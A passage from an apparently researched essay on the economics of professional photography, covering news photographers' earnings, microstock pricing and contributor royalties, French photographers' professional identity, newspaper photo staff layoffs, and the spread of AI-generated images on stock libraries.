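Newspapers lost advertising to the internet, which would have left them less money for pictures even if photographers had still been using film. This hurt news photographers, but there were too few of them for it to explain the national figures. Publishers of newspapers, magazines, books and directories accounted for only about 3 percent of photographers' jobs in 2010. If those photographers had earned twice the average and all of them had stopped working, the occupation's total earnings would have fallen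 by about 6 percent. The true effect could be larger, because this estimate leaves out freelancers who sold to publishers and any staff dismissed before 2010. Earnings from weddings and portraits would provide a good test, since families' spending on those does not depend on advertising revenue. If those earnings fell as much as earnings from news work, lost advertising cannot be the main cause.

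The recession is a more plausible cause because it affected every kind of customer. It could also have increased the number of photographers, if people who lost other jobs took up paid photography. But Waldfogel's comparison runs from 2000, near the end of a boom, to 2016, well into a recovery, so a temporary drop in spending should have largely disappeared by then. In the tax records for other creative businesses, average earnings stopped falling in 2009 but had not recovered by 2016. That is weak evidence against a purely temporary effect, because the records mostly exclude photography studios and a recession can do lasting damage.

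Other wedding suppliers could help measure the recession's effect. Caterers and florists lost income from many of the same couples, but digital cameras didn't make their trades easier to enter. A difference-in-differences study would compare the change in photographers' earnings with the change in theirs and attribute the gap to something specific to photography. The comparison would be imperfect because florists also faced competition from online ordering. Year-by-year figures would help too. If the recession drove people into photography, the number of photographers should have risen fastest from 2008, especially in places with heavy job losses.

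The effect of online marketing is harder to separate from that of digital cameras. Websites let photographers reach customers in the next city, and let local customers compare a dozen photographers' prices in an evening. A town's only studio would therefore have faced more competition even if everyone had kept shooting on film. Comparing towns can help separate the two effects, because digital cameras went on sale across the country at about the same time, while fast internet reached some towns years before others. If earnings fell earlier in the towns that were connected first, online competition probably played a large part, but if they fell everywhere at once, digital cameras are the likelier cause.

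Part-time work could explain a large fall in annual earnings without any fall in hourly pay. If hourly pay and total earnings both stay the same, photographers' total hours must also stay the same. If those hours are divided among 250,000 people instead of 150,000, the average week falls from 40 hours to 24. Some might have wanted a full-time income but been unable to find enough clients, while others might have been happy to photograph a few weddings a year alongside another job.

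The American Community Survey records how many hours people say they usually work, so researchers could calculate photographers' hourly earnings from the same source Waldfogel used for annual earnings. A decline in hourly earnings would suggest lower prices or more unpaid time spent editing and looking for clients, whereas steady hourly earnings would mean photographers were mostly working fewer paid hours.

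Easier entry remains the best explanation for the two trends together. Lost advertising would reduce earnings but gives people no reason to take up photography, and a recession would push people into it mainly while other jobs were scarce. Part-time work and online marketing fit the rise in numbers better, but they are partly results of the same technology. Someone who photographs six weddings a year now needs only a camera and a computer, but could hardly have justified a darkroom for that much work.

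How much established photographers lost is a separate question, which could be answered most directly by following individuals. Linked tax records could show what people who were photographers in 2000 earned in each later year, including those who left for other work. Combined with data on their hours and their prices for similar assignments, the records would show whether they were paid less for the same work, worked less, or kept their earnings while many low-earning newcomers pulled down the average.

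## What did online stock libraries do to the price of a photograph?

Stock pictures have better price records than anything else photographers sell, because online libraries publish their prices and the largest ones report to investors. In the early 2000s, microstock libraries began charging a few dollars for the kind of picture that traditional agencies licensed for hundreds. The average price of a download then rose for more than a decade at Shutterstock, one of the biggest microstock companies. Contributors did not share evenly in that growth, and by 2018 the average contributor earned far less than in 2011.

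### From $400 to $1

Before microstock, a company typically paid hundreds or thousands of dollars to commission or license an image, according to Shutterstock's IPO prospectus, *Amendment No. 6 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2012). Only larger companies with substantial marketing budgets could afford that. Shutterstock had an interest in making its competitors look expensive, but photographers described similar prices.

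The Calgary library iStockphoto pioneered the cheaper model. In 2006, the journalist Jeff Howe wrote in *Wired* about a stock photographer who was losing business to iStockphoto and similar sites, where members of the public could sell their own pictures. Birdhouse's *Crowdsourcing*, a blogger's summary of the article, gives iStockphoto's prices as $1 to $10, compared with a more traditional $400. At those prices, 40 pictures for a charity's website would have cost $40 to $400 at iStockphoto and $16,000 at an agency. In practice, a charity with a small budget would have bought at most one or two pictures from the agency.

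Customers paid iStockphoto in credits. According to Pearson's *Crowdsourcing Markets*, the smallest purchase was ten credits for $12, and a picture cost between one and 15 credits, or $1.20 to $18. Larger files cost more. Since a poster needs a larger file than a web page, iStockphoto could charge more for some valuable uses without asking customers how they planned to use the picture, though this was only a crude substitute for rights-managed pricing.

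Getty Images, which sold pictures at traditional prices, bought iStockphoto for $50 million in 2006. Getty presumably reasoned that if some of its customers were going to switch to cheaper pictures, they might as well buy them from Getty. By 2008, iStockphoto's annual revenue had passed $100 million, half of it profit, according to notes on a talk by Howe in Joho the Blog's *[berkman] Jeff Howe on crowd sourcing*.

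Shutterstock had opened in 2003 with a different offer, a subscription that let customers download many pictures for a flat fee. In 2008 it added "On Demand" packs for people who needed only a few. A year later it began promising to cover up to $10,000 of a customer's legal costs or damages over a picture. That mattered to businesses, which had good reason to worry whether an unknown amateur had obtained a model's permission. Shutterstock's reviewers also checked every image before putting it on sale. Buyers could therefore get some of the protection they expected from an agency at a small fraction of the price.

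Traditional stock photography, the expensive kind, still took more than half of the money in the market eight years after Shutterstock opened, by one estimate. L.E.K., a consulting firm that Shutterstock hired for its prospectus, estimated that customers spent about $4 billion on ready-made commercial images in 2011, including video and illustrations. Traditional stock photography accounted for $2.3 billion of that, and L.E.K. expected it to stay at that level until 2016. The estimate does not cover the years before microstock, so it does not show how much business the traditional agencies had already lost.

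### How a subscription becomes a royalty

Subscribers pay by the month, but contributors earn money only when someone downloads their pictures. In its prospectus, Shutterstock gives the example of a customer who pays $249 for a one-month subscription and downloads 100 images, which earns the company $2.49 per image. The basic royalty on a subscription download was $0.38, according to *Shutterstock Has 41% Growth In 2012*, an article in Pickerell's stock photography trade newsletter (Pickerell, 2013). At that rate, the contributors of those 100 images would share $38, or 15 percent of the fee.

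If the same customer downloaded 200 images, contributors would receive $76, or 31 percent. Shutterstock's most popular plan allowed 25 downloads a day, or 750 in a 30-day month. If that plan cost $249, a customer who used the whole allowance would generate $285 in royalties, more than the subscription price. Shutterstock could offer this limit only because most subscribers downloaded far fewer images. The fixed royalty per download protected contributors when a customer downloaded many images, but they earned nothing extra when a customer paid for a month and downloaded three.

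Contributors earned more from downloads sold outside subscriptions. A customer who bought five On Demand images for $49 paid $9.80 for each, and Shutterstock set its royalties so that contributors received a similar percentage whichever plan the customer chose. According to the prospectus, royalties grew by $10.8 million, or 47 percent, in 2011, which implies a total of about $34 million. That was 28 percent of revenue, or an average of $0.58 per download.

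The contributors' share changed little over the following years. Pickerell put it at about 30 percent for 2012, about 28 percent for 2013 (*Shutterstock Reports $235.5 Million For 2013*, 2014) and 27 percent for 2017 (*Shutterstock 2017 Financial Results*, 2018). How Shutterstock divided that share among contributors did change. By 2022 it paid tiered royalties, which depended on how many licences a contributor sold in a year and on the customer's plan, according to Shutterstock's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Two photographers can therefore receive different amounts for identical sales, and the one who sells only occasionally usually gets less.

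### How many downloads replace one licence?

Suppose a photographer and a traditional agency split a $400 licence fee equally, leaving the photographer with $200. The number of microstock sales needed to earn the same amount depends on the kind of sale:

| Kind of sale, about 2012 | Photographer's royalty | Sales needed to earn $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock subscription, basic rate | $0.38 | 527 |
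| Shutterstock, average of all downloads | $0.67 | 299 |
| Shutterstock On Demand, at 28% of $9.80 | $2.74 | 73 |
| iStockphoto, contributor free to sell elsewhere | $2.50 to $4.00 | 50 to 80 |

The $0.67 average is Pickerell's estimate, and the iStockphoto range is what he had heard from many contributors. He thought iStockphoto's higher royalties were misleading, because Shutterstock had about 7.5 times as many downloads. A photographer with equally large collections on both sites might sell seven or eight pictures on Shutterstock, earning about $5 in total, for every one sold on iStockphoto. This comparison depends on his estimate of iStockphoto's downloads, but it would explain why many photographers told him they earned more from Shutterstock.

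In 2012, Shutterstock customers made 76 million downloads from a library that held 23.3 million images at the end of the year, or about 3.3 downloads per image. At that rate, a photographer would need about 90 pictures in the library to get nearly 300 downloads a year and earn $200, as much as one traditional sale would bring in.

This comparison does not prove that traditional agencies paid photographers better overall. Many pictures in agency files never sold, and a group of 90 might have produced ten sales in a good year or none in a bad one. Microstock contributors could also usually offer the same picture through several libraries at once. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to know how much a typical photographer earned from an agency around 2000 per picture on file, including the unsold ones.

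The calculation does help explain who could afford to supply microstock. Someone who already had 90 good vacation photographs could upload them and treat any income as a bonus, while a professional who had to hire models and a studio needed to recover those costs before making a profit.

### Did volume make up for price?

Between 2009 and 2022, Shutterstock's downloads grew fivefold and its revenue per download more than doubled, while US consumer prices rose by a little over a third.

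| Year | Paid downloads (millions) | Revenue per download | Images in library at year end (millions) | Downloads per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 34.0 | $1.80 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 44.1 | $1.88 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 2011 | 58.6 | $2.05 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| 2012 | 76.0 | about $2.23 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| 2016 | 167.9 | at most $2.94 | 116.2 | 1.4 |
| 2018 | 179.6 | $3.40 | 241.7 | 0.7 |
| 2020 | 180.0 | $3.68 | 360 | 0.5 |
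| 2021 | 180.0 | $4.16 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 2022 | 173.3 | $4.40 | 600 | 0.3 |

The first three rows come from the prospectus and the last three from the *Form 10-K*. The 2018 figures are from Shutterstock's annual results. The 2012 and 2016 figures are based on Pickerell's 2013 article and *Shutterstock 2016 Financial Results* (Pickerell, 2017). For those two years, revenue per download is total revenue divided by downloads, which slightly overstates the 2016 figure if some revenue came from other products.

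The company also changed how it calculates revenue per download and how it counts images. In 2012 it divided all its revenue by downloads, but by 2022 it left out revenue from custom work and from sales of data for training AI models. It counted only images on its main website until 2022, when it began including its other brands, which accounts for part of that year's jump from 400 million to 600 million images. These changes are too small to reverse the main trends.

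#### Why the average price rose

Shutterstock's average price per download rose because more customers were choosing expensive plans. Its chief financial officer, Tim Bixby, told investors in early 2013 that the company had not raised prices for several years. This composition effect can be large. If 5 percent of downloads cost $9.80 and the rest cost $2.49, the average is $2.86. If the expensive downloads grow to 10 percent, the average rises 13 percent to $3.22, though neither price has changed.

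Video also raised Shutterstock's average revenue per download, because the company charged much more for a clip than for a photograph and counted both as downloads. According to *Low Slow Sales Growth For Shutterstock* (Pickerell, 2019), video sales could account for the entire increase, and the average price of a still image might be falling. Shutterstock would have to report photographs separately to settle the question. Even an average price for still images would cover more than photographs, because drawn illustrations called vectors made up 32 percent of downloads in 2011.

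#### Buyers

Customers were the most obvious beneficiaries. In 2011, Shutterstock's 550,000 customers each paid about $219 and downloaded about 107 images on average. The same amount would have covered roughly half of one $400 licence.

These customers gained from the lower prices, but much less than the difference between the two price lists suggests, because hardly any of them would have bought those 107 downloads at $400 each. A shop owner who would have paid up to $5 for a picture and paid $2 gained $3. Subscribers also downloaded pictures they never published, since trying another one in a layout cost nothing extra.

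Many of the customers were probably new to buying pictures. Shutterstock's 25 largest customers provided less than 2 percent of its revenue in 2011, so it did not depend on a few big companies that had left the agencies. Not every cheap download replaced an expensive sale. Shutterstock later pursued larger clients more actively, which put it in more direct competition with traditional agencies. By 2022, its sales teams for businesses with special requirements brought in 39 percent of revenue.

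#### Platforms

Shutterstock sold enough photographs to more than make up for their low prices. Its revenue grew from $61 million in 2009 to $828 million in 2022, partly because it bought other companies, and its net income grew from $19 million to $76 million.

Profits grew more slowly than sales because attracting customers was expensive. Shutterstock spent 18 percent of revenue on sales and marketing in 2009 and 25 percent in 2022. Over the same period, operating profit fell from 32 percent of revenue to 11 percent. The contributors' share stayed roughly level until at least 2018, so the company paid for advertising, software and staff mostly out of its own margin. Some of the money that buyers once paid photographers and their agents now went to search engines for advertising.

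#### Contributors

Contributors as a group also earned more. Shutterstock's royalties grew from about $34 million in 2011 to about $166 million in 2018, according to the prospectus and Pickerell (2019), in *Shutterstock 2018 Financial Results*. But the number of people and pictures sharing the money grew much faster:

| Year | Total royalties | Contributors | Royalties per contributor | Royalties per image in library |
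|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $34 million | 35,000 | about $970 | $1.94 |
| 2013 | $66 million | 55,000 | about $1,200 | $2.00 |
| 2018 | $166 million | 650,000 | $256 | $0.69 |

Until about 2013, new customers seem to have arrived quickly enough that each picture earned as much as before, even though the library was growing by millions of images a year. Then supply grew faster than demand. Between 2013 and 2018, the library grew sevenfold, while royalties grew two and a half times. Downloads reached 187.8 million in 2019, according to Shutterstock's results for that year, but had fallen to 173.3 million by 2022.

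The figures per contributor are less reliable than those per image. The 2011 row uses the number of approved contributors in the October 2012 prospectus, the 2013 row uses active contributors, and the 2018 number is implied by Pickerell's total and average. Some of the apparent increase in contributors could come from counting people who uploaded a few pictures and never returned. By 2022, Shutterstock had more than 2.3 million approved contributors. Even if it had paid them its entire cost of revenue, which also included card fees, web hosting and customer service, they would have received only $137 each.

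Even so, someone who joined in 2008 with a popular set of business pictures might have kept most of those sales, while newcomers' pictures went unseen. But a contributor earning the average per picture would have needed 2.8 times as many pictures in 2018 as in 2011 to make the same money, so anyone who stopped uploading was likely to earn less.

The decline also made planned shoots harder to justify. Suppose a photographer spends a day with a hired model and produces 50 usable pictures. Those pictures would have earned $97 a year at the 2011 average and about $34 at the 2018 average. The best stock photographers did far better than average, but they also had to compete with people who photographed their own families and so paid nothing for models.

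### Who the contributors were

In *Moving the crowd at iStockphoto*, Brabham (2008) surveyed members of the microstock site online, received 651 responses, and described the members as "quite homogenous and elite" rather than a random sample of people with cameras. Their strongest motives were to make money, improve their skills and have fun. Brabham had expected recognition from other members to matter more, based on earlier research on open-source software, which volunteers write together and give away.

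Although money was important to contributors, most did not live on what they earned from microstock. In Selling-Stock's *Microstock Photography Survey Results*, only 17 percent of respondents said they got at least 80 percent of their monthly income from microstock. About 41 percent got less than 10 percent, and 70 percent got less than 40 percent. For most respondents, microstock supplemented their income from other work, which could well have been photography.

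Some microstock contributors were certainly established stock photographers. About a third of the respondents also had pictures with Corbis, Getty or Jupiter, which sold at higher prices. Some professionals supplied both markets, so the common account of amateurs undercutting professionals is too simple. A photographer might have disliked microstock's effect on prices but still reasoned that refusing to take part would not raise them.

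Both surveys probably overrepresent committed contributors, since people who had uploaded a few pictures and then stopped were unlikely to read a trade newsletter or fill in a questionnaire. The share of contributors who earned a living from microstock was probably below 17 percent, and it must have fallen further as libraries admitted hundreds of thousands more people.

Shutterstock described its contributors in 2022 as ranging from "part-time enthusiasts to full-time professionals". As a sign of their diversity, it noted that the five highest earners accounted for less than 2 percent of downloads. In a group of 2.3 million, that is weak evidence of equality, because each of the five could still have had 9,000 times as many downloads as the average contributor. One would need to know what the top 1 percent or 10 percent earned to tell whether microstock supported a sizable group of professionals.

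### Pictures used without payment

Online libraries also competed with unlicensed copying, which was free. The web made photographs as easy to copy as to buy, and a business that had never licensed one might not know that it needed a licence or where to find a cheap one. If businesses copied photographs mainly because licences cost too much or were hard to find, cheaper licences could turn some of those businesses into customers.

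Luo and Mortimer (2023), in *Infringing use as a path to legal consumption*, ran an experiment with firms caught using expensive digital images without permission. They emailed each firm a link to a page where it could license the image it had used, and some of the emails also linked to a much cheaper licensing option. Firms that learned of the cheaper option were 14 times as likely to buy a licence.

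The increase was probably less dramatic than it sounds, because almost none of the other firms bought a licence. If one firm in a thousand bought one after the ordinary email, 14 in a thousand would have done so after the email with the cheaper option, and the other 986 would still have paid nothing. The firms in the experiment also already knew someone had caught them, so they may respond differently from a business choosing its first picture.

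Still, with 14 times as many buyers, a seller would earn more from the cheaper licence as long as it cost more than a fourteenth of the original price. For a $400 picture, that is about $29, well above what microstock libraries usually charged. The risk is that customers who already pay $400 will hear about the cheaper licence too.

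## How did photographers' sense of their profession change?

Film-era photographers in France did not need a licence or a diploma to work, so they needed other ways to show that they were not amateurs. Sylvain Maresca, a sociologist at the University of Nantes, described several of these in a 2010 conference talk, published in ENS Louis-Lumière's *Nouvelles perspectives pour les photographes professionnels* (2023). He had interviewed about 20 photographers, chosen for their variety. Most photographers who ran shops seemed to have a technical diploma, which set them apart from the amateurs whose film they developed. Professional cameras served the same purpose.

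In advertising and fashion, many photographers had trained at a school, but contacts mattered more than training. Press photographers often played down technique and called themselves self-taught, to suggest that they had an eye for a picture that no school could teach. This brought them closer to artists, but it also made them harder to tell from amateurs, most of whom were self-taught too.

Newcomers learned on the job how professionals behaved. Shops took apprentices, advertising photographers hired assistants, and newspapers employed staff photographers. A staff job also showed outsiders that an employer thought the photographer worth a regular salary. Membership in a professional society or union was another credential, but these groups could not stop non-members from working.

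Even photographers with staff posts had less standing than the reporters they worked with. *Textual DNA*, by Reich and Klein-Avraham, examined 8,800 photographs and news items from five daily newspapers, including the *New York Times* and *Le Figaro*, and found that photographers' bylines lagged behind reporters' throughout the twentieth century. Press photographers therefore lacked secure recognition even before digital cameras.

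Digital cameras mainly weakened the technical distinctions between professionals and amateurs. Amateurs could buy similar equipment and see their mistakes at once, and having a darkroom no longer carried much prestige. How much this hurt photographers depended on what they sold. A shop owner who had invested heavily in a color laboratory told Maresca that digital was "worse than anything". Another, who sold expensive portraits modeled on classical painting, called it a false problem because the work had never been only technical.

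Keeping up with the technology also became more expensive. From 2010, Maresca and the economist Dominique Sagot-Duvauroux interviewed about 30 French photographers who had started on film, and later some younger ones. Maresca reports in *Les photographes face au numérique* (2013) that most photographers adopted digital cameras between 2000 and 2005, largely because agencies, printers and important clients demanded digital files. Over ten years, they had to replace their equipment four or five times. They were spending more on professional equipment while it was doing less to distinguish them from amateurs.

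### What photographers offered instead

Many photographers began delivering finished, retouched files, taking over work that laboratories and printers' technicians had done. One advertising photographer spent 240,000 francs, about €46,000, on a digital camera in 1997, expecting to earn the money that had gone to those technicians. He won new clients, but they would not pay for the extra work. Another started charging by the hour instead of by the picture, but still struggled to justify two hours of retouching to clients who thought it took five minutes.

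Advertising photographers had usually passed the cost of film on to their clients, so the clients kept most of the saving when film disappeared. The photographers were left with hours of computer work that they found hard to bill for. Photographers who worked for publishers had often paid for film themselves, so they at least saved that money.

Photographers did better when a picture required elaborate preparation. Food photography held up well because someone has to prepare the dish and photograph it before it spoils. Some studios increased their revenue by offering a wide choice of natural settings and digitally inserting doors, windows, furniture or fireplaces into them. Simple pictures for packaging or small illustrations began to pay badly, and some companies started taking their own.

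Other photographers relied on personal style. An illustration photographer who had lost his usual clients told Maresca that people would now choose him for who he was. Several whose commissions were declining returned to personal projects they had neglected for years, such as documentary series, exhibitions and self-published books. These projects were a way to stand out, but Maresca noted that success was uncertain, especially financially.

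Photographers also appealed to reliability and professional judgment. The portrait specialist acknowledged that wedding guests with cameras were competition, "but not for a real professional". That claim is hard to disprove, because one can always say that a photographer who lost work to amateurs wasn't a real professional. Maresca thought the falling number of marriages had probably hurt wedding photographers more than the guests had.

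News and documentary photographers could point to their ethical standards, which a camera cannot meet for them. For *State of Photography 2022*, Pixley, Smith-Rodden and colleagues (2022) asked 1,325 photographers from at least 87 countries which responsibilities were integral to their work. The most common answer, from 29 percent, was to be accurate and truthful. Another 17 percent said they should consider how a picture might harm the people in it. The survey took place only once, so it doesn't show whether photographers cared more about ethics than they had when they used film.

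Most French photographers also worked for several kinds of customers. For *Le métier de photographe*, a study for the French culture ministry, Vauclare and Debeauvais (2014) sent a questionnaire to 6,000 photographers in the records of Agessa, which ran social insurance for authors, and received 3,011 replies. Most of the results cover the 2,618 respondents whose main occupation was photography. About 84 percent of those who named their markets earned money from more than one. The most common main source of income was corporate communication, such as staff portraits and pictures of company events. Among photographers who relied mainly on this work, 19 percent had once held a press card and only 7 percent still did, so some had evidently moved into corporate work from journalism.

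Photographers in the survey also blamed other changes more often than competition from amateurs. Asked which change had hurt photography most, 24 percent of those who answered chose microstock, 20 percent the volume of images in circulation, 18 percent digital technology, and 13 percent competition from amateurs. Yet digital technology was also the most common choice for the most beneficial change, at 58 percent.

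By 2023, few French photographers seem to have worried about their technical skills. In the *Baromètre de la Photographie 2023* (Union des Photographes Professionnels, 2023), a photographers' union survey, more than four times as many respondents worried about falling income as about lacking technical training. Worry about AI ranked between the two.

These studies contain little evidence about people who gave up photography. Maresca heard that many older photographers had closed their businesses, some of them in debt, but he could not say how many. Interviews in 2010 could reach photographers who had survived by developing a personal style, but may have missed those who had tried the same thing, failed and moved to another trade.

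### The loss of newspaper staff jobs

Between 2000 and 2012, American newspapers cut a larger share of their visual staff than of their reporters. *At newspapers, photographers feel the brunt of job cuts* (Anderson, 2013) reports that the number of full-time photographers, artists and videographers fell 43 percent, from 6,171 to 3,493, while the number of reporters and writers fell 32 percent.

Much of this loss came from the general decline of newspapers. If they had cut visual staff at the same rate as reporters, about 1,970 of the 2,678 jobs would have disappeared. The loss of the other 700 or so needs an explanation specific to pictures.

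Between 2010 and 2012, newspapers cut 18 percent of visual jobs but only 6 percent of reporting jobs. Calculating back from those figures gives declines of about 31 percent for visual staff and 28 percent for reporters over the previous decade. The two groups therefore fared similarly while news photographers were going digital. The gap opened mainly after smartphones and social media had spread, when editors could get pictures from reporters and bystanders. Donald Winslow of the National Press Photographers Association gave another reason for the cuts, saying that some of the photographers were veterans whose relatively high salaries made them tempting targets.

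In the best-known layoffs, the *Chicago Sun-Times* dismissed its 28 staff photographers in May 2013 and turned to reporters with iPhones. According to Poynter (2013), the paper began mandatory training in "iPhone photography basics". John H. White, a Pulitzer Prize winner who was among those dismissed, said it was as if the paper had "deleted a whole culture of photojournalism".

*Newsday* had done much the same in 2008, when it laid off its 20-person photo department and later rehired some of the staff in multimedia jobs. WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, notes that Tim Knight, *Newsday*'s publisher in 2008, was in charge of the *Sun-Times* in 2013.

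The *Sun-Times* justified the layoffs as part of a move toward online video. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cheap shot* reports that the newspaper later rehired four of the photographers and laid off its video team. Learning to shoot video would not necessarily have protected a photographer's job, though it might have seemed sensible at the time of the layoffs.

### What happened to the pictures

The *Times Herald-Record* in Middletown, New York, laid off its last four staff photographers later in 2013. Tara Mortensen and Peter Gade, two journalism researchers, compared the pictures the newspaper printed in the six months before the layoffs with those from the six months after. The American Press Institute's *What do newspapers lose when they use non-professional photography* reports that the share of pictures by non-professionals rose from 19 to 33 percent. The newspaper still used professional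 pictures from news agencies, but it published fewer pictures overall and displayed them less prominently.

Mortensen and Gade sorted 488 professional and 409 non-professional pictures into four types. Informational pictures, such as mug shots, record facts with little emotion or creativity. Graphically appealing pictures have an interesting angle or perspective, emotional ones show the human side of their subjects, and intimate ones give the viewer a sense of private connection.

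| Type of picture | Professional | Non-professional |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 49.2% | 82.2% |
| Graphically appealing | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| Emotional | 25.4% | 10.3% |
| Intimate | 1.8% | 0% |

Professional pictures were also about twice as likely to show action, but the two groups often photographed different things. Seventy-seven percent of the non-professional pictures were local, compared with 29 percent of the professional ones. A news agency sends out the most dramatic pictures from a whole country or the world, while a reporter with a phone may have only a town council meeting to photograph. Mortensen agreed that the subjects might explain some of the difference. A fairer test would send a professional and a non-professional to the same event.

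The average picture in the newspaper probably changed less than the table suggests. If each group had kept producing the same kinds of pictures and only the groups' shares had changed, the share of informational pictures would have risen from about 55 to 60 percent. Agency pictures reduced the effect, but agencies rarely cover a school play or a local fire in Middletown, so local news probably lost more than the average shows.

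*After the crop*, a master's thesis, found a similar decline in quality when it compared 1,288 pictures from four mid-size regional newspapers before and after staff cuts. Because it covers four papers, the result is less likely to reflect one editor's decisions. But shrinking newspapers were also losing pages and money, so a comparison with similar papers that kept their photographers would help show how much of the decline came from the staff cuts.

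### Who gained from easier entry

Women made up a growing share of French photographers. The profession grew by 37 percent in about 15 years, according to the Ministère de la Culture. Using the national employment survey, Vauclare and Debeauvais found that the number of men rose 25 percent over that period and the number of women 85 percent. Although women held only 21 percent of the jobs in the mid-1990s, these growth rates imply that they accounted for nearly half of the increase.

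It is not clear how much digital cameras contributed to the rise in women's share of photographers. In the employment survey, that share dipped to 18 percent around 2000 and climbed to 28 percent by about 2010, which fits the arrival of digital cameras fairly well. But Agessa's records show a slow, steady rise from 13.5 percent in 1994 to 21 percent in 2013 that began well before most professionals went digital. Women may have been entering photography for the same reasons they were entering other professions.

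Women's pay remained much lower than men's. Among photographers registered with Agessa in the Paris region, women earned an average of €26,981 in 2013 and men earned €41,185. Women photographers were younger on average, but age does not explain the gap, since women under 35 in the region earned 38 percent less than men in the same age group. The figures do not account for hours or type of work.

More photographers could also set up businesses outside the Paris region. About 60 percent of photographers registered with Agessa lived there, compared with 24 percent of those who used a simplified form of self-employment that France introduced in 2009. The new rules may have contributed to this spread as much as cheap cameras did. These businesses were very small. Even photographers with no other registered activity earned less than €6,000 a year from them on average, in every age group.

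International surveys are less helpful for tracking who became a photographer. The World Press Photo Foundation surveyed entrants to its annual contest between 2015 and 2018 and found that news photographers were mostly white, male and Western. Nearly half of the respondents to *State of Photography 2022* were women, but the difference doesn't establish a trend. Pixley and colleagues, who ran the 2022 survey, warn that it probably overrepresented women because it circulated through groups such as Women Photograph, and that the contest entrants probably underrepresented them.

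*State of Photography 2022* shows how insecure many photographers' careers were. Photographers answered the survey between December 2020 and April 2021, when the pandemic had canceled much of their work. Half of the respondents earned less than $40,000 a year after tax, and only half worked full time as photographers. Among women, 46 percent were questioning whether staying in the industry was financially worthwhile.

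Respondents who were women, non-binary or people of color had a median income of $20,000 to $29,999, compared with $40,000 to $49,999 for everyone else. Some of this gap probably reflects where people lived, since the median was $10,000 to $19,999 for photographers who did not identify as coming from a Western country. Prices are lower in many non-Western countries, so the difference in living standards was likely smaller than the difference in dollars.

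### Did the new identity raise pay?

In the French ministry's survey, 55 percent of photographers said their income had fallen over the previous three years, and 25 percent said it had risen. This suggests that personal style and versatility had not generally made up for the loss of technical barriers, though incomes might have fallen further if photographers had not adapted.

The best-paid photographers in the survey, who earned more than €30,000 a year, were more likely than others to work on commission, especially in fashion and advertising. Most worked only in photography. They were also less likely to have the old credential, a professional diploma in photography or a related field. Photographers who earned less than €15,000 sold more often through galleries or directly to customers, and did more artistic and illustration work.

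This fits Maresca's observation that complex commissioned work held its value better than simple pictures. It gives less support to the idea that photographers in general could earn more by presenting themselves as artists. But the survey cannot separate cause from effect, because photographers may have turned to galleries after their commissions declined. A personal reputation can pay well for a few people. In 2013, the 16 percent of Agessa photographers who earned more than €50,000 received 52 percent of the group's total income, though some of them may have succeeded through contacts or business skill.

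Versatility also meant more work. Some respondents to the ministry's survey complained of having to be photographer, photo lab, graphic designer and webmaster at once. In a later survey by Céreq (2019), a French research center on employment and training, 78 percent of photographers reported fatigue and weariness. Since Céreq surveyed only photographers, its figure does not show whether they were more tired than other self-employed people.

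Photographers' attachment to their profession may have held their pay down. In the ministry's survey, 63 percent were pessimistic about the occupation's future, yet 77 percent wanted to expand their own business and only 6 percent said they wanted to change jobs. The 6 percent figure understates how unsettled many were, since more than 800 gave reasons why they might leave, most often insecurity and low income. Still, people who are reluctant to leave an occupation will accept worse terms to stay in it. Maresca noticed the same thing among newcomers, who took poorly paid work in the hope of establishing themselves and so lowered prices for established photographers.

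## What have image generators done to online picture markets?

Online stock libraries, which had once let amateurs sell alongside professionals, started filling with generated pictures in 2022. The change was greatest at Adobe Stock, where Robert Kneschke, a photo producer who blogs about the trade, counted 8.5 million AI images in May 2023, 2.5 percent of the collection. By April 2025 his count was 313 million, compared with 342 million other images that contributors had taken about 20 years to upload, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Adobe disputed the percentage.

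In *Image Market*, a survey of the German picture trade, Bauernschmitt (2026) found that 48 percent of Adobe Stock's files were AI images on March 9, 2026 (432.5 million of 894.4 million). The number of AI images had therefore grown by about 11 million a month since Kneschke's count. Adobe had been accepting more than 29 million a month in early 2025, but that May it limited how many images each contributor could upload.

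Together, the two counts imply that Adobe also added 120 million other images in 11 months, far more than in the previous two years, so the later total probably includes kinds of files that Kneschke left out. AI images may already be the majority if counted his way. The true number of AI images could also be higher because contributors label their own work. In *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* (2025), a post on Adobe's user forum, one contributor complained that countless unlabeled AI images were getting past the filter.

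Other libraries offered far fewer AI images. Shutterstock had 9.1 million in a collection of 542.9 million, less than 2 percent, and Getty Images had none among its 273 million pictures. Of the twelve German agencies that told Bauernschmitt how many pictures they held, only two sold AI images, 3,050 in total.

We can't learn much about what customers buy from what a picture library contains. The analysis firm Stock Performer estimated early on that AI images on Adobe Stock earned an average of $0.17 a month each, compared with $0.0375 for other images, according to Notebookcheck's *AI-generated images found to make more money on Adobe Stock*. But the AI images were all new, while many of the others had been on sale for years, so age may explain some of the gap.

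### When one stock library admitted AI images

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large, unnamed stock library to find out whether AI images take sales from human-made ones. In December 2022 the library announced that it would accept AI images if contributors labeled them, and the policy took effect six months later. For legal reasons, the library continued to bar AI images from subjects tied to real brands, such as Starbucks or Tesla.

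The brand subjects serve as the control group in a difference-in-differences comparison. If uploads fall for "tennis ball" but not for "Starbucks", AI images are a likely cause.

The unit of analysis for every result is one search keyword in one month. The data cover 1,841 keywords, 395 of them brands. Before the policy, the average unbranded keyword attracted about ten active artists and 37 new images a month. An artist who uploads pictures under five keywords counts five times, so we cannot tell from the results how many people joined or left the library.

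Two of the paper's best-known figures are also too low, because the introduction treats natural logarithms as percentages. The economists' estimate for new images was 0.786 in logarithms, so the number of new images was multiplied by e^0.786, or 2.19. That is an increase of 119 percent, rather than the 78 percent given in the introduction. The 39 percent given for sales should likewise be about 48 percent. The 88 percent increase in active artists is already converted.

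The table shows the converted estimates for the period after AI images went on sale, relative to the brand subjects:

| Change per keyword and month | All subjects | Mostly without people | Mostly with people | Smaller subjects | Larger subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +87% | +145% | +163% | +85% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −23% | −17% | −13% | −25% |
| Active artists | +88% | +64% | +109% | +100% | +79% |
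| Artists uploading human-made images | −22% | −24% | −20% | −18% | −25% |
| Images sold | +48% | +33% | +59% | +63% | +35% |
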